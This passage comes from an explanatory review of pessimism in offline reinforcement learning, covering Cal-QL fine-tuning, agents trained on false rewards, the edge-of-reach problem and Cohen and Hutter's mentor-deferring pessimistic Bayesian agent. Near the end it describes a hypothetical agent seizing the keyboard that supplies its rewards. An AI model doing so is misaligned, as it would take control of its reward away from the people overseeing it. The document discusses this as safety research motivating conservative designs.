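| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

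NEUBAY set a new best score on seven datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of the 7 with middling behaviour and moderately varied actions, and only 3 of the 15 with middling behaviour and narrow records.

On one such dataset, for a hopping robot, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best pessimistic method scored 110.8. Adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score to 105.8. In the mazes, however, even a small penalty cut its average score from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four mazes where it had scored at all. Ni and colleagues blame the mazes' narrow data, frequent physical contacts and rare rewards, which make the world hard to model and explore.

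It is less clear how much of NEUBAY's performance comes from learning during use. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the D4RL walking and running score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and the NeoRL score rose from 64.7 to 66.8, but the score on the four mazes fell from 43.2 to 1.3. The robot scores are therefore mainly evidence that long simulated runs help, and the bandit and the mazes are better evidence that memory helps. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common in the field, but an agent with only its records couldn't do it.

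### What happens when a pessimistic agent gets new experience?

Memory changes what these agents do within an episode, but their networks stay fixed, and APE-V returns to its initial beliefs when the next episode starts. Developers can instead keep training the agent on what happens when it acts, which researchers call online fine-tuning. The new data should correct the low values that pessimism produced, but in practice the agent often gets worse before it improves.

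Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, trained CQL on records of a robot arm picking up an object and placing it in a bowl. The agent reached about half the highest possible return. When fine-tuning began, its performance dropped, and it needed a large amount of new experience to recover.

This happened because CQL's values were far below the true ones. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 10 and CQL values it at 3. During fine-tuning the agent tries another action that is worth 5, and its estimate for that action rises to 5. Since 5 is more than 3, the policy shifts to the worse action. The agent recovers once new data raises its estimate for the better action too.

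Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning) changes one line of CQL so that training stops pushing values down once they fall below the value of a reference policy. The reference is normally the behaviour policy, whose returns are in the records. If the behaviour policy earns 7 in the example, the good action's estimate stays at about 7 or above, and the action worth 5 can't displace it.

Over 11 tasks, fine-tuning raised Cal-QL's average score from 44 to 90 and CQL's from 42 to 71. The difference was greatest with narrow records. On a maze task where all the records had the same start and goal, CQL's performance dropped when fine-tuning began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With varied records, the two did about equally well. Switching off pessimism did not help. When Nakamoto and colleagues trained with CQL and then fine-tuned with soft actor-critic, which is not pessimistic about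 actions missing from the records, the average fell from 42 to 29.

These agents kept training on the old records alongside their new experience. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested continued training on new experience alone. On a simulated kitchen task, CQL's success rate fell almost to zero and stayed low. Cal-QL's also fell, then recovered, but Cal-QL struggled to improve on its starting level. Zhou and colleagues trace the fall to the targets used in training. New experience leads the agent to actions that pessimistic training has given very low values, and those values feed into its estimates for the actions it has just taken. If the agent keeps using CQL, the penalty lowers the values of untried actions further.

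Their remedy is to let the old policy act unchanged for the first 5,000 steps, and then to train on those and later steps with an ordinary online method without pessimism. The resulting agent learned faster and scored higher than earlier methods, including those that kept the records.

No single method works everywhere. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function, trained just before fine-tuning so that it can adapt to new data without disrupting the policy. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), which studies offline learning as a stage of online training, reports that fine-tuning with IQL, an offline method, lowered performance in most of its robot environments. For a hopping robot, performance dropped sharply but was better after a million steps than at the start, so a shorter test would have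 shown a loss instead of a gain. Cal-QL ended up behind the alternatives in every environment.

In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such conflicting results. They compare the average return of the trained policy with that of the records. If the policy is better, fine-tuning should protect it, and if the records are better, the agent should keep training on them. This rule predicted the better approach in 45 of 63 settings and the wrong one in 3. It did well where either the policy or the records were clearly better, but was right in only 2 of the 8 settings where they were about equal.

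Staying near the wrong data can also narrow an agent's behaviour. Some agents contain a separate model that imitates the recorded behaviour and keeps the policy close to it. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that if this model keeps training on the agent's own recent actions after the records are gone, it quickly loses the variety of the original behaviour. The agent then tries a narrower range of actions, which leaves its value function with less to learn from. Freezing the imitation model broke this loop and substantially improved fine-tuning with three algorithms on seven groups of tasks.

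Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that offline training should prepare an agent for later learning. If training leaves an action with almost no chance of being chosen, the agent may not return to it even when a few tries would show that it is good, so they want policies to keep some probability on uncertain actions. They acknowledge that relaxing pessimism brings back the problem of overestimated values, and that existing benchmarks rarely test whether a policy improves during use.

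### When one trial can be fatal

The right amount of pessimism depends partly on how long the agent will be in use. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) study this in bandits in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. If the agent has only one pull, optimism can waste it on an unfamiliar arm, but over many pulls optimism helps because the agent can use what it learns. Their algorithm moves from pessimism towards optimism as it makes more pulls, and at any point does nearly as well as the better of the two.

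Sentenac and colleagues also measure how much worse an agent does than the policy that produced the records. That policy is often the one people currently use, and they would not want a replacement to do worse. For a hospital, this comparison may be a better standard than average return.

The case for trying unfamiliar actions depends on the agent surviving its mistakes. In the two-armed bandit, a bad pull loses at most one reward, and the agent can go back to arm 0. A patient killed by a trial gets no benefit from what the agent learns. Benchmarks don't show this difference, because a simulated robot that falls over is reset for the next episode.

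Suppose the usual action earns 50. A new action earns 80 with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 it earns nothing and is fatal. The new action earns 79.2 on average, so an agent that maximises average return takes it. An agent that takes a hundred separate risks of this size has a 63 per cent chance of dying from one of them.

An agent that maximizes average reward can still refuse the new action, but only if the designers choose a suitable reward for death and the agent's models include the danger. If death counts as −3,000, for example, the action's average drops to 49.2 and the agent refuses it. But records made by careful people may contain no fatal accidents. NEUBAY gives each of its 100 models equal weight, so a danger that none of them predicts has no effect on its choice. CQL can avoid an action the data doesn't cover without predicting what would go wrong. Ni, Derman and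 colleagues themselves suggest putting penalties back where safety is critical, and Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that a policy can avoid risk and still learn from what it observes.

However, pessimism does not protect against harm that the recorded behaviour already causes. If a hospital's standard treatment fails in a third of patients and an untried one would fail in a tenth, a pessimistic agent will keep recommending the standard treatment.

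## Does good performance show that the agent's model is right?

An agent that always recommends a hospital's standard treatment will do about as well as the hospital does, whatever it believes about the treatments it never recommends. Its success is therefore evidence only about the standard treatment. Two sets of experiments show that a pessimistic agent's score can be a poor measure of whether what it has learned is true. In one, researchers trained agents on false rewards, and many still did well. In the other, many agents failed even though they were given a perfect model of how the world responds to each action.

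### Good behaviour from false rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained agents on this data with five offline methods, including CQL and ATAC (whose pessimism is backed by proofs), and scored them by the true reward.

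Some of the tasks came from D4RL, where one-legged and two-legged robots earn reward for moving forward and staying upright, and a run ends when the robot falls. A third robot, the cheetah, only has to run fast, and its runs always last 1,000 steps. When the researchers changed the rewards for the first two robots, they also removed the falls from the records. The fair comparison is therefore with agents that had the true rewards but whose records also lacked the falls.

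| Records | Copying the records | Method | True rewards | True rewards, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, half-trained | 53.3 | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| One-legged robot, varied behaviour | 26.7 | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | | CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
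| Two-legged robot, half-trained | 68.1 | ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| | | CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Cheetah, half-trained and expert | 67.9 | ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| | | CQL | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

On the first dataset, ATAC scored higher with each kind of false reward than with the true ones. The negated rewards penalize the robot for every step it stays upright and for moving forward, but the robot trained on them still stayed upright and moved forward.

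CQL's results are harder to interpret. It scored 89.0 on the first dataset with negated rewards, but almost nothing on the two-legged robot with zero or random rewards. Those low scores can't be due to the false rewards, because CQL also scored 2.1 on the robot with the true rewards once the falls were removed. Li, Misra and colleagues suspect that CQL's training becomes unstable without records that mark the end of a run.

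The effect weakens or disappears on the varied records and on the cheetah. With negated rewards, ATAC lost about half its score on the varied records. With every false reward, it did worse than copying on the cheetah, and with negated rewards both methods scored close to the half-trained policy there.

The researchers also ran tests on 15 robot-arm tasks. In one, inserting a peg into a hole, copying the records succeeded 58 per cent of the time, ATAC with true rewards 82 per cent, and ATAC with negated rewards 92 per cent. CQL rarely succeeded at this task, whichever rewards it was given, but it closed a drawer at least 96 per cent of the time with each kind of false reward, compared with 91 per cent with the true ones.

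For each dataset and each kind of reward, the researchers tried up to four degrees of pessimism and kept the one that scored best under the true reward. The true rewards therefore influenced the choice of settings, although training never used them. The basic finding doesn't rest on this paper alone, because Shin, Dragan and Brown had also seen offline methods do well on D4RL's robots with zero or random rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues learned of that work after submitting their own.

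### Why staying within the records can be enough

Pessimism gives a low value to anything that leads out of the covered data. An agent that plans far ahead will therefore give up some recorded reward to avoid reaching a state from which every action is uncovered. Li, Misra and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves a constrained problem:

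maximise the recorded reward, subject to never leaving the covered data

The proof works because a pessimistic agent must do well under every reward function that matches the records, whatever rewards that function assigns to uncovered actions. One such function assigns a very large negative reward to every uncovered action, and the agent can do well under it only by staying where it has data. The proof covers MOReL and a variant of MOPO with a large enough penalty, but the experiments tested neither.

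The constraint produces good behaviour only if the data have a helpful bias. A five-by-five grid world shows how the constraint and the bias work together. The agent starts in a corner and has 20 steps. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for every other action. Of the 500 recorded runs, 100 take the best route to the key and 400 go into the lava, where the recording stops. An agent that reaches the key can stay there, so those runs last all 20 steps.

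Copying the most common action in each state leads into the lava and scores −1.19. A pessimistic method called PEVI scores 0.92, the best possible, whether it is given true, zero, random or negated rewards. PEVI gives a very low value to any state that has no recorded action at that point in the run, and the lava leads to such a state. If that value is −10, then with negated rewards the route into the lava totals about −9 (about 1, then −10), while the route to the key totals −0.92. So the agent goes to the key, even though the negated rewards make reaching it a loss.

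Many real datasets have a similar bias. Engineers stop a robot before it breaks, and doctors don't continue a treatment that is obviously killing the patient. If staying within such data is enough to behave well, the agent can succeed because the reward is correct or because the dataset is helpful, and its score doesn't show which. When the reward is wrong, more varied data can make the agent behave worse, because it has more ways to behave badly while staying within the data. A harmful bias is also hard to remove. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that relabelling the rewards may not correct social prejudice in the records.

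They conclude that offline learning is intrinsically safe if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. Their test gave mixed results. They deleted every unsafe step from the data for 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, counting one exactly at the limit, while the best specialised method for each task stayed within it on seven. But on the four tasks that required moving in a circle, ATAC's safety costs were about three to six times the limit.

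An agent trained on negated rewards has a world model that is badly wrong about rewards. In the grid world, it expects to gain from lava and lose from the key. But the records of where each move led were still correct. The experiments therefore show that an agent can succeed with a false objective, but they do not show how well it would do with false beliefs about the effects of its actions.

### Failure with perfect dynamics

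MOPO and similar methods penalise the agent where its learned dynamics, the part of the world model that predicts the next state, may be wrong. If model error were the main danger, a perfect model should make the penalty unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned dynamics with the true simulator and leaving the rest of training unchanged. The table gives average scores over three D4RL datasets for each robot. MOBILE is a newer method of the same kind as MOPO, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

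| Robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| One-legged | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Two-legged | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

On five of the nine datasets, MOBILE lost between 84 and 96 per cent of its score. With the true simulator there is no uncertainty left to penalise, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero. Sims and colleagues infer that all such methods would fail in the same way. That follows only for methods that share the rest of the procedure, in particular its short simulated runs, which cause the trouble as follows:

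1. Each simulated run starts from a recorded state and stops after a few steps, often one or five, so that the model's errors can't build up.
2. Some states are so far from the records that the agent can reach them only on the last step of a run. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.
3. Training uses the value of such a state to compute the target for the step before it. But no simulated step ever starts there, so training never corrects that value.
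4. If the value is too high, the error spreads to earlier states and the policy heads for the edge.

Suppose every recorded state is at position 0 on a line, the agent can move one place per step, and runs last five steps. The agent can reach position 5 only at the end of a run. If the true value of position 5 is 10 and the network's estimate is 20, then with γ at 0.99 the target for moving there from position 4 is 9.9 too high. The error is still 9.6 when it has passed back to position 1.

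In the two-action example at the start, the agent corrected an overestimate by acting on it. Here it acts on the overestimate and reaches the overestimated state, but the run ends before it can learn anything there. The error can also reinforce itself, because a single network supplies all the values and raising those of nearby states can raise the untrained one as well.

Without a penalty, the estimated values on one dataset for the two-legged robot grew beyond ten billion, even with a learned model. The model would have had to predict rewards of about 100 million per step to produce such values, but its predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards.

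Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple task where an agent moves around a plane. They trained the agent with the true dynamics but stopped each run after 10 steps, although a full episode had 30. The agent improved at first, then began to aim for places it had never tried, and finally headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge of its reach, ignoring the rewards. When they supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, the agent learned the task. These corrections affected 0.4 per cent of the states used in training.

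RAVL applies pessimism to values instead of dynamics. It trains an ensemble of Q-functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. The estimates differ most for states whose values training never corrects, so using the lowest one lowers the target most for the states where pessimism is needed. RAVL works with both learned and true dynamics.

### Was the old penalty working by accident?

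Sims and colleagues argue that the dynamics penalties in earlier methods were mainly, and accidentally, protecting against the edge-of-reach problem. A model is usually less certain far from the records, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to be. But the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q-functions was only moderate, at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. The true-dynamics test is stronger evidence, because it shows that the procedure needs some protection even when the model has no errors.

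Penalties for model error may still be useful. Sims and colleagues say that the learned models for D4RL's main tasks are highly accurate, so there was little model error to protect against. On harder tasks, where the agent sees only images, they kept a dynamics penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

Later work supports the diagnosis. NEUBAY relies on long simulated runs instead of a penalty. When Ni and colleagues shortened those runs, its value estimates became far too high, which brought its scores down to 5 or below on 16 datasets.

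An agent can also fail with a correct model because it doesn't look far enough ahead. In a counterexample from *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent counts only the rewards of the next few steps. A policy that collects quick rewards is best by that measure, but not over the whole episode. Better predictions wouldn't correct this, because the fault is in the objective.

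### Tests that could separate a correct model from a helpful dataset

A score is weak evidence of whether an agent's model is right, since an agent with perfect dynamics can score 7.7 and an agent with negated rewards can score 91.5. These results don't show that learned models are usually wrong.

Li, Misra and colleagues propose training each method on false rewards as well as true ones. If the agent does nearly as well with false rewards, the benchmark says little about its ability to use true ones. They measure a dataset's helpful bias as

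best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score with zero, random or negated rewards)

If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give a bias of about 11.8 for the half-trained one-legged robot data and 1.7 for the mixed cheetah data. If the lowest score equals the best possible score, the bias is infinite. The bias depends on the method as well as the dataset, and computing it requires runs in the true environment.

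The true-dynamics test similarly replaces the learned world model with the true dynamics. If the agent performs worse with the true dynamics, some other part of the method depended on the learned model's errors or on the penalty for them. If it performs equally well with both, the learned model may be accurate, or the agent may never go where that model is wrong.

To tell those two apart, researchers need to check the model's predictions directly and report the results separately for covered and uncovered actions. An agent that avoids an uncovered action gets the same score whatever reward that action would bring. In a simulator, a researcher can take the action a few times only for testing and compare the results with the prediction. Published scores average over what the chosen policy does, so they don't measure how accurate the model is about actions the policy avoids.

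In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often don't document the real runs they use to choose settings, and that existing methods can't reliably predict a policy's performance from the records alone.

Their alternative, SOReL, trains an ensemble of world models as an approximate posterior and runs the policy in each of them. The median return is its prediction of real performance, and the spread shows how far to trust that prediction. On simulated robots, the prediction's average error was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q evaluation, a standard way to estimate a policy's value from records. A companion method, TOReL, uses the same kind of model to choose settings for other algorithms, such as IQL, without real runs. Fellows and colleagues report that it did about as well as, or better than, a leading method that tunes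 with real runs.

This clearly improves predictions of how a chosen policy will do. It can't establish what an action the records don't cover would do, because worlds that differ only in that action's effects can produce the same records. A different kind of evaluator, for robots that work from camera images, has a related weakness. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) acknowledges that its estimates can be too high or too low depending on the dataset and are not expected to be reliable outside it.

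Researchers who work with simulators can learn what an untried action does by trying it. In a hospital, someone would have to give the untried treatment to a patient, so the people who evaluate the agent lack the same data as the agent.

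## How does the pessimistic Bayesian agent avoid unprecedented events without ever testing them?

An offline agent has nobody to consult about an action that its records don't cover. A mentor can help by acting while the agent watches. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that learns as it goes and can hand any decision to a mentor. They wanted it to avoid disasters that its designers can't define precisely enough to forbid.

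In a simple, unchanging world, the agent could limit itself to actions it had seen the mentor take in the same state. But in a complicated world the same state rarely recurs, and if the world changes, an action that was once safe may no longer be. Cohen and Hutter therefore let each world model depend on the agent's whole history. They assume realizability, meaning that the agent's set of world models and its set of mentor models each include the true one. Both sets can be infinite but must be countable.

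### The worst case among the most believable models

The agent starts with some belief in every world model and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. At each step it then does the following:

1. Rank the world models by how much it currently believes them.
2. Keep models from the top of the list until their combined belief exceeds a set share, β.
3. Find each policy's lowest value under any of the kept models. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
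4. Choose the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter scale values to the same range. Uehara and Sun's offline agent also maximises a worst case over models that fit its data, but Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps updating its beliefs while it acts.

Suppose the agent has four models of what a familiar plan and a new plan would earn.

| World model | Belief | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
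|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |

With β at 0.85, the agent keeps A and B, whose combined belief is 0.90. The new plan earns at least 0.8 in both, so the agent takes it. With β at 0.95, the agent must also keep C, which lowers the new plan's pessimistic value to 0.1, so the agent takes the familiar plan. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which averages over all four models, would value the new plan at about 0.79.

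### When the agent hands over to the mentor

The agent's beliefs about the mentor change only when the mentor acts. Before each action, the agent decides whether to defer:

1. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, each with a probability equal to the agent's belief in it.
2. Work out what that mentor would earn in that world from now on.
3. Add a random positive number to the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy.
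4. Defer if the mentor's value is higher than this sum.

The agent also defers whenever its best pessimistic value is exactly zero, meaning every policy earns nothing in at least one kept model. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. They require real rewards to stay above some small positive number, and prove that, with probability one, the zero condition then arises only finitely often.

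The comparison favours the mentor, because the agent judges the mentor by a random draw from its beliefs and itself by the worst case. In the four-model example, with β at 0.95 and a random number uniform between 0 and 2, the agent might think the mentor is equally likely to always take the new plan or always take the familiar one. If the agent draws the new-plan mentor and model A, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's own is 0.5, so the agent defers if the random number is below 0.4, which has a one-in-five chance. Over all possible draws, the agent defers on about 8 per cent of steps.

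If the mentor then takes the new plan, the agent sees what the plan earns and can start to distinguish models A and B from C and D. If the mentor takes the familiar plan, the agent concludes that the mentor always does this. It now expects the mentor to earn 0.5, which it can earn by itself, so it stops deferring. Its beliefs in the four models do not change. The agent defers when it expects the mentor to do better and never just to find out whether C is true.

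### What Cohen and Hutter prove

The performance theorem compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation. Over time, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it.

To see why, suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The agent's belief in the truth stays above some minimum, so it would keep drawing the true world and the true mentor, and it would keep deferring to the mentor. As it watched the mentor, all the models it keeps would come to agree on what the mentor's policy earns, and the pessimistic value of copying the mentor would rise to its true value. The agent would then do at least as well as the mentor by choosing the policy with the highest pessimistic value, which contradicts the supposition.

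Once the mentor has no lasting advantage, the agent has little reason to defer, and Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent may still never stop deferring altogether. If the probability at step t were 1/t, the agent would defer about 7 times in its first thousand steps and 14 times in its first million, and the total would keep growing. Neither theorem gives a time by which its result must hold. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but an agent in an arbitrary environment can fall into a trap it can't leave, which rules out general bounds on its total loss.

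The safety theorem is about events. An event E is a set of histories that each end with an action, such as all the histories in which someone has just pressed a certain red button. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, over its whole lifetime:

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Here μ is the true environment, w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in it, and c_E is a constant that depends on the event. The bound approaches 1 as β does. When β is close to 1, if E ever happens, the mentor will almost certainly have taken the action that completed it.

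The designers don't have to define E. They only have to set a limit on the computing time and memory a program would need to check whether E has just happened, and give the agent every world model within a related limit. In a forum post of the same name (2020), Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." Nobody knows how to write that as a formal rule, but designers might still be able to say how hard it would be to check.

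### A false model that nothing refutes

The proof rests on a world model that Cohen and Hutter build for each event:

1. Let μ_E be identical to the true environment until E happens. From then on, every reward is zero.
2. A program can simulate μ_E by simulating the true environment and checking for E at every step. If E is easy enough to check, μ_E is within the computing limits, so it is one of the agent's models. Let c_E be the agent's initial belief in μ_E divided by its initial belief in μ.
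3. Until E happens, the two models give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so their posterior ratio stays at c_E.
4. If the agent's belief in μ_E is greater than 1 − β, the kept models must include μ_E, because all the others together don't reach the share β.
5. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition holds and the mentor acts. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E.

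The protection can now fail only if bad luck lowers the agent's belief in the truth, and its belief in μ_E with it, until the latter is at 1 − β or below. Cohen and Hutter bound this risk with Doob's inequality, a standard result about fair games. If the true environment generates the data, one divided by the agent's belief in the truth behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, in that the next step doesn't change it on average. A gambler who starts with 100 has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever reaching 10,000, because a higher chance would make the game profitable on average. Likewise, the agent's belief in the truth has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

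The model μ_E is normally false. Real rewards would stay positive after E, and a single positive reward then would refute the model. The agent avoids E because it still takes μ_E seriously, which it does only because nobody has caused E. The guarantee therefore depends on the same kind of missing evidence that kept the two-action agent from correcting an underestimate.

The guarantee also ends once the event has happened. If the mentor presses the red button once and a positive reward follows, the theorem no longer limits the agent's use of the button. Pressing it a second time is a separate event with its own model and constant, so the agent may still avoid it. But that model is slightly more complicated, so the agent may assign it less probability.

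### How much pessimism does the guarantee need?

If the agent's initial belief in the truth is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, its initial belief in μ_E is 0.00001. For the bound to reach 99 per cent, 1 − β has to be a hundredth of 0.00001, so β has to be 0.9999999.

| β | Guaranteed probability of not causing E first |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | None |
| 0.99999 | None |
| 0.999999 | 90 per cent |
| 0.9999999 | 99 per cent |
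| 0.99999999 | 99.9 per cent |

At 0.99, the formula gives −999, which is no guarantee. Such an agent may still avoid E for other reasons, since the bound covers the worst case.

One value of β protects against many events at once. The guarantee can fail only if the agent's belief in the truth falls too low, and if that belief stays high enough for an event with c_E = 0.001, it is also high enough for every event with a larger constant. In the example, the agent therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of never being the first to cause any event with c_E of at least 0.001.

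The agent needs more pessimism to avoid more complicated events. Many Bayesian agents halve their initial belief in a model for every extra bit in the shortest program that simulates it. If checking for E adds 10 bits, c_E is about 0.001, as in the example. If it adds 40 bits, c_E is about a trillionth, and β would need about sixteen nines after the decimal point.

Cohen and Hutter suggest easing the requirement by letting the mentor take the first steps and treating the agent's beliefs at the end of that period as its starting point. If this raises the agent's belief in the truth from 0.01 to 0.5, the β required for 99 per cent drops to 0.999995. But unless the mentor causes E, watching the mentor can't change c_E, because the posterior ratio stays the same. Even if the agent became almost certain of the truth, β would still have to be about 0.99999.

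### Harmless and useful novelties

The proof does not depend on what E would actually do. If E is "a patient receives the new drug" and the drug would cure that patient, the agent still has an unrefuted model in which every reward after the first dose is zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore prescribes the old drug, for the same reason that it leaves the red button alone.

Some novel events can't be avoided, and the agent does learn about those. Consider the event "the agent's millionth step". It's easy to check, so a pessimistic enough agent will keep a model in which all rewards stop at that step. Every action at the millionth step causes the event, so every policy has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent defers to the mentor. The mentor acts, and a positive reward arrives, which rules out the model. The agent never gets such a test of the new drug because it can always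 use the old one.

The mentor could still try the drug, but it gets fewer chances as time goes on. Early on, the agent defers often and learns from whatever the mentor does. Later, it knows how much reward the mentor's usual behavior brings and can get as much by itself, so it defers less and less. If the mentor hasn't tried the drug by then, the agent won't try it and will rarely give the mentor a chance to. The performance theorem still holds because it compares the agent only with a mentor who doesn't use the drug either.

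Cohen and Hutter informally describe a case where a designer would want this refusal to test. An agent works for people in Oxford, who type its rewards into a computer. It might have one model in which reward depends on how satisfied those people are, and another in which reward depends only on which keys someone presses. Both fit everything it has seen. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models gives this plan a low value, because the people would be unhappy and the first model would predict low reward, so it carries on satisfying them. Cohen's post suggests that this behaviour would need a much lower β than a strong guarantee against killing everyone would.

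Two further results follow from the safety theorem. If a program within the computing limits can check which actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take them either. The agent also probably has no reason to cause an unprecedented event as a means to something else, because in the kept model μ_E nothing that comes after the event has any value.

### A mentor who flips a coin

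The agent can stay within precedent without copying the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's coin-flip example, the agent can choose heads for a reward of 1 or tails for a reward of 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it averages 0.75.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the agent's long-run share of heads is more than half, with probability one. This follows from the performance theorem, which requires the agent to match the mentor's value of 0.75 from every late enough point in its history, up to a vanishing error. If the agent alternated between heads and tails, its value would be too low whenever tails came next (about 0.737 with a discount factor of 0.9). To keep its value high enough at those points, it has to choose heads more than half the time. The theorem doesn't imply that it will choose heads every time.

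The agent gains in this example by choosing better between two actions that the mentor also takes. The mentor's behavior covers both, so the agent knows how much reward each one earns. The example therefore gives no reason to expect an improvement that depends on an action the mentor never takes.

Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approached 1, and they use the example to show that it doesn't. An observer watches the choices and compares two hypotheses, that they come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased towards heads. If the agent is choosing, the observer will eventually become 99 per cent sure of the bias, whereas there is only a small chance of this ever happening if the mentor is choosing.

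But "the observer becomes 99 per cent sure" is itself an event that is easy to check. It happens with probability one, yet the safety theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to make it happen for the first time. So the mentor probably completes the event by flipping a head on one of its turns. The agent's earlier choices have brought the history to a point where one ordinary flip by the mentor is enough.

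This is harmless for a biased-looking coin, but for a catastrophe it weakens the argument that an event won't happen if neither the agent nor the mentor would cause it. A mentor who would never get into a dangerous situation may have to act in one that the agent created. The agent's step into that situation could also count as an unprecedented event. Cohen's post points out that the theorem can apply to the event "an action that will probably lead to E", but this may be much harder to check than E itself.

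### Could anyone build it, and would it be useful?

Nobody could run the agent as defined, except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that closely approximates it by examining every possible history up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two possible rewards and nothing else to observe, there are more than 10²⁷⁶ such histories.

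Cohen's post calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and adds that practical shortcuts might ruin the safety results. Cohen later worked on part of this problem in a doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023). The thesis argues that such agents need faster ways to measure uncertainty, and develops a faster version of Gaussian process modelling, a statistical method whose predictions come with error estimates.

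The post also proposes replacing the search for the worst of the kept models with an adversary, a second program that looks for a simple world model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. Cohen's later post *Safety cases for Pessimism* turns this into a training method. The adversary trains a world model to give the agent low rewards, but the model must still predict the data almost as well as the best available one. The agent practises in this simulated world and can try new actions there as often as it likes but, as with MOPO's simulated steps, the results are not evidence about the real world.

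Cohen concedes in a post that the agent may not be useful at a level of pessimism that would justify confidence in its safety. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β at 0.99 could do better than a human mentor, because people often fail to notice and exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. But in the worked example, a β of 0.99 gave no guarantee. The argument would have to hold at a β with many more nines, where it is much weaker because fewer patterns are that certain. An agent that pessimistic would also need more observations before it began to act for itself.

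Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the same difficulty in a comment under Cohen's post. He compares the agent to impact measures, which penalize an AI system according to how much it changes the world. In both cases, the designers want caution that doesn't depend on knowing what people value. Shah doubts that one setting can rule out every catastrophe and still leave a system useful enough to replace other kinds of AI, since the agent might defer all the time. He still thinks the basic idea is underrated, because a system that does nothing drastic in new situations would avoid the worst outcomes.

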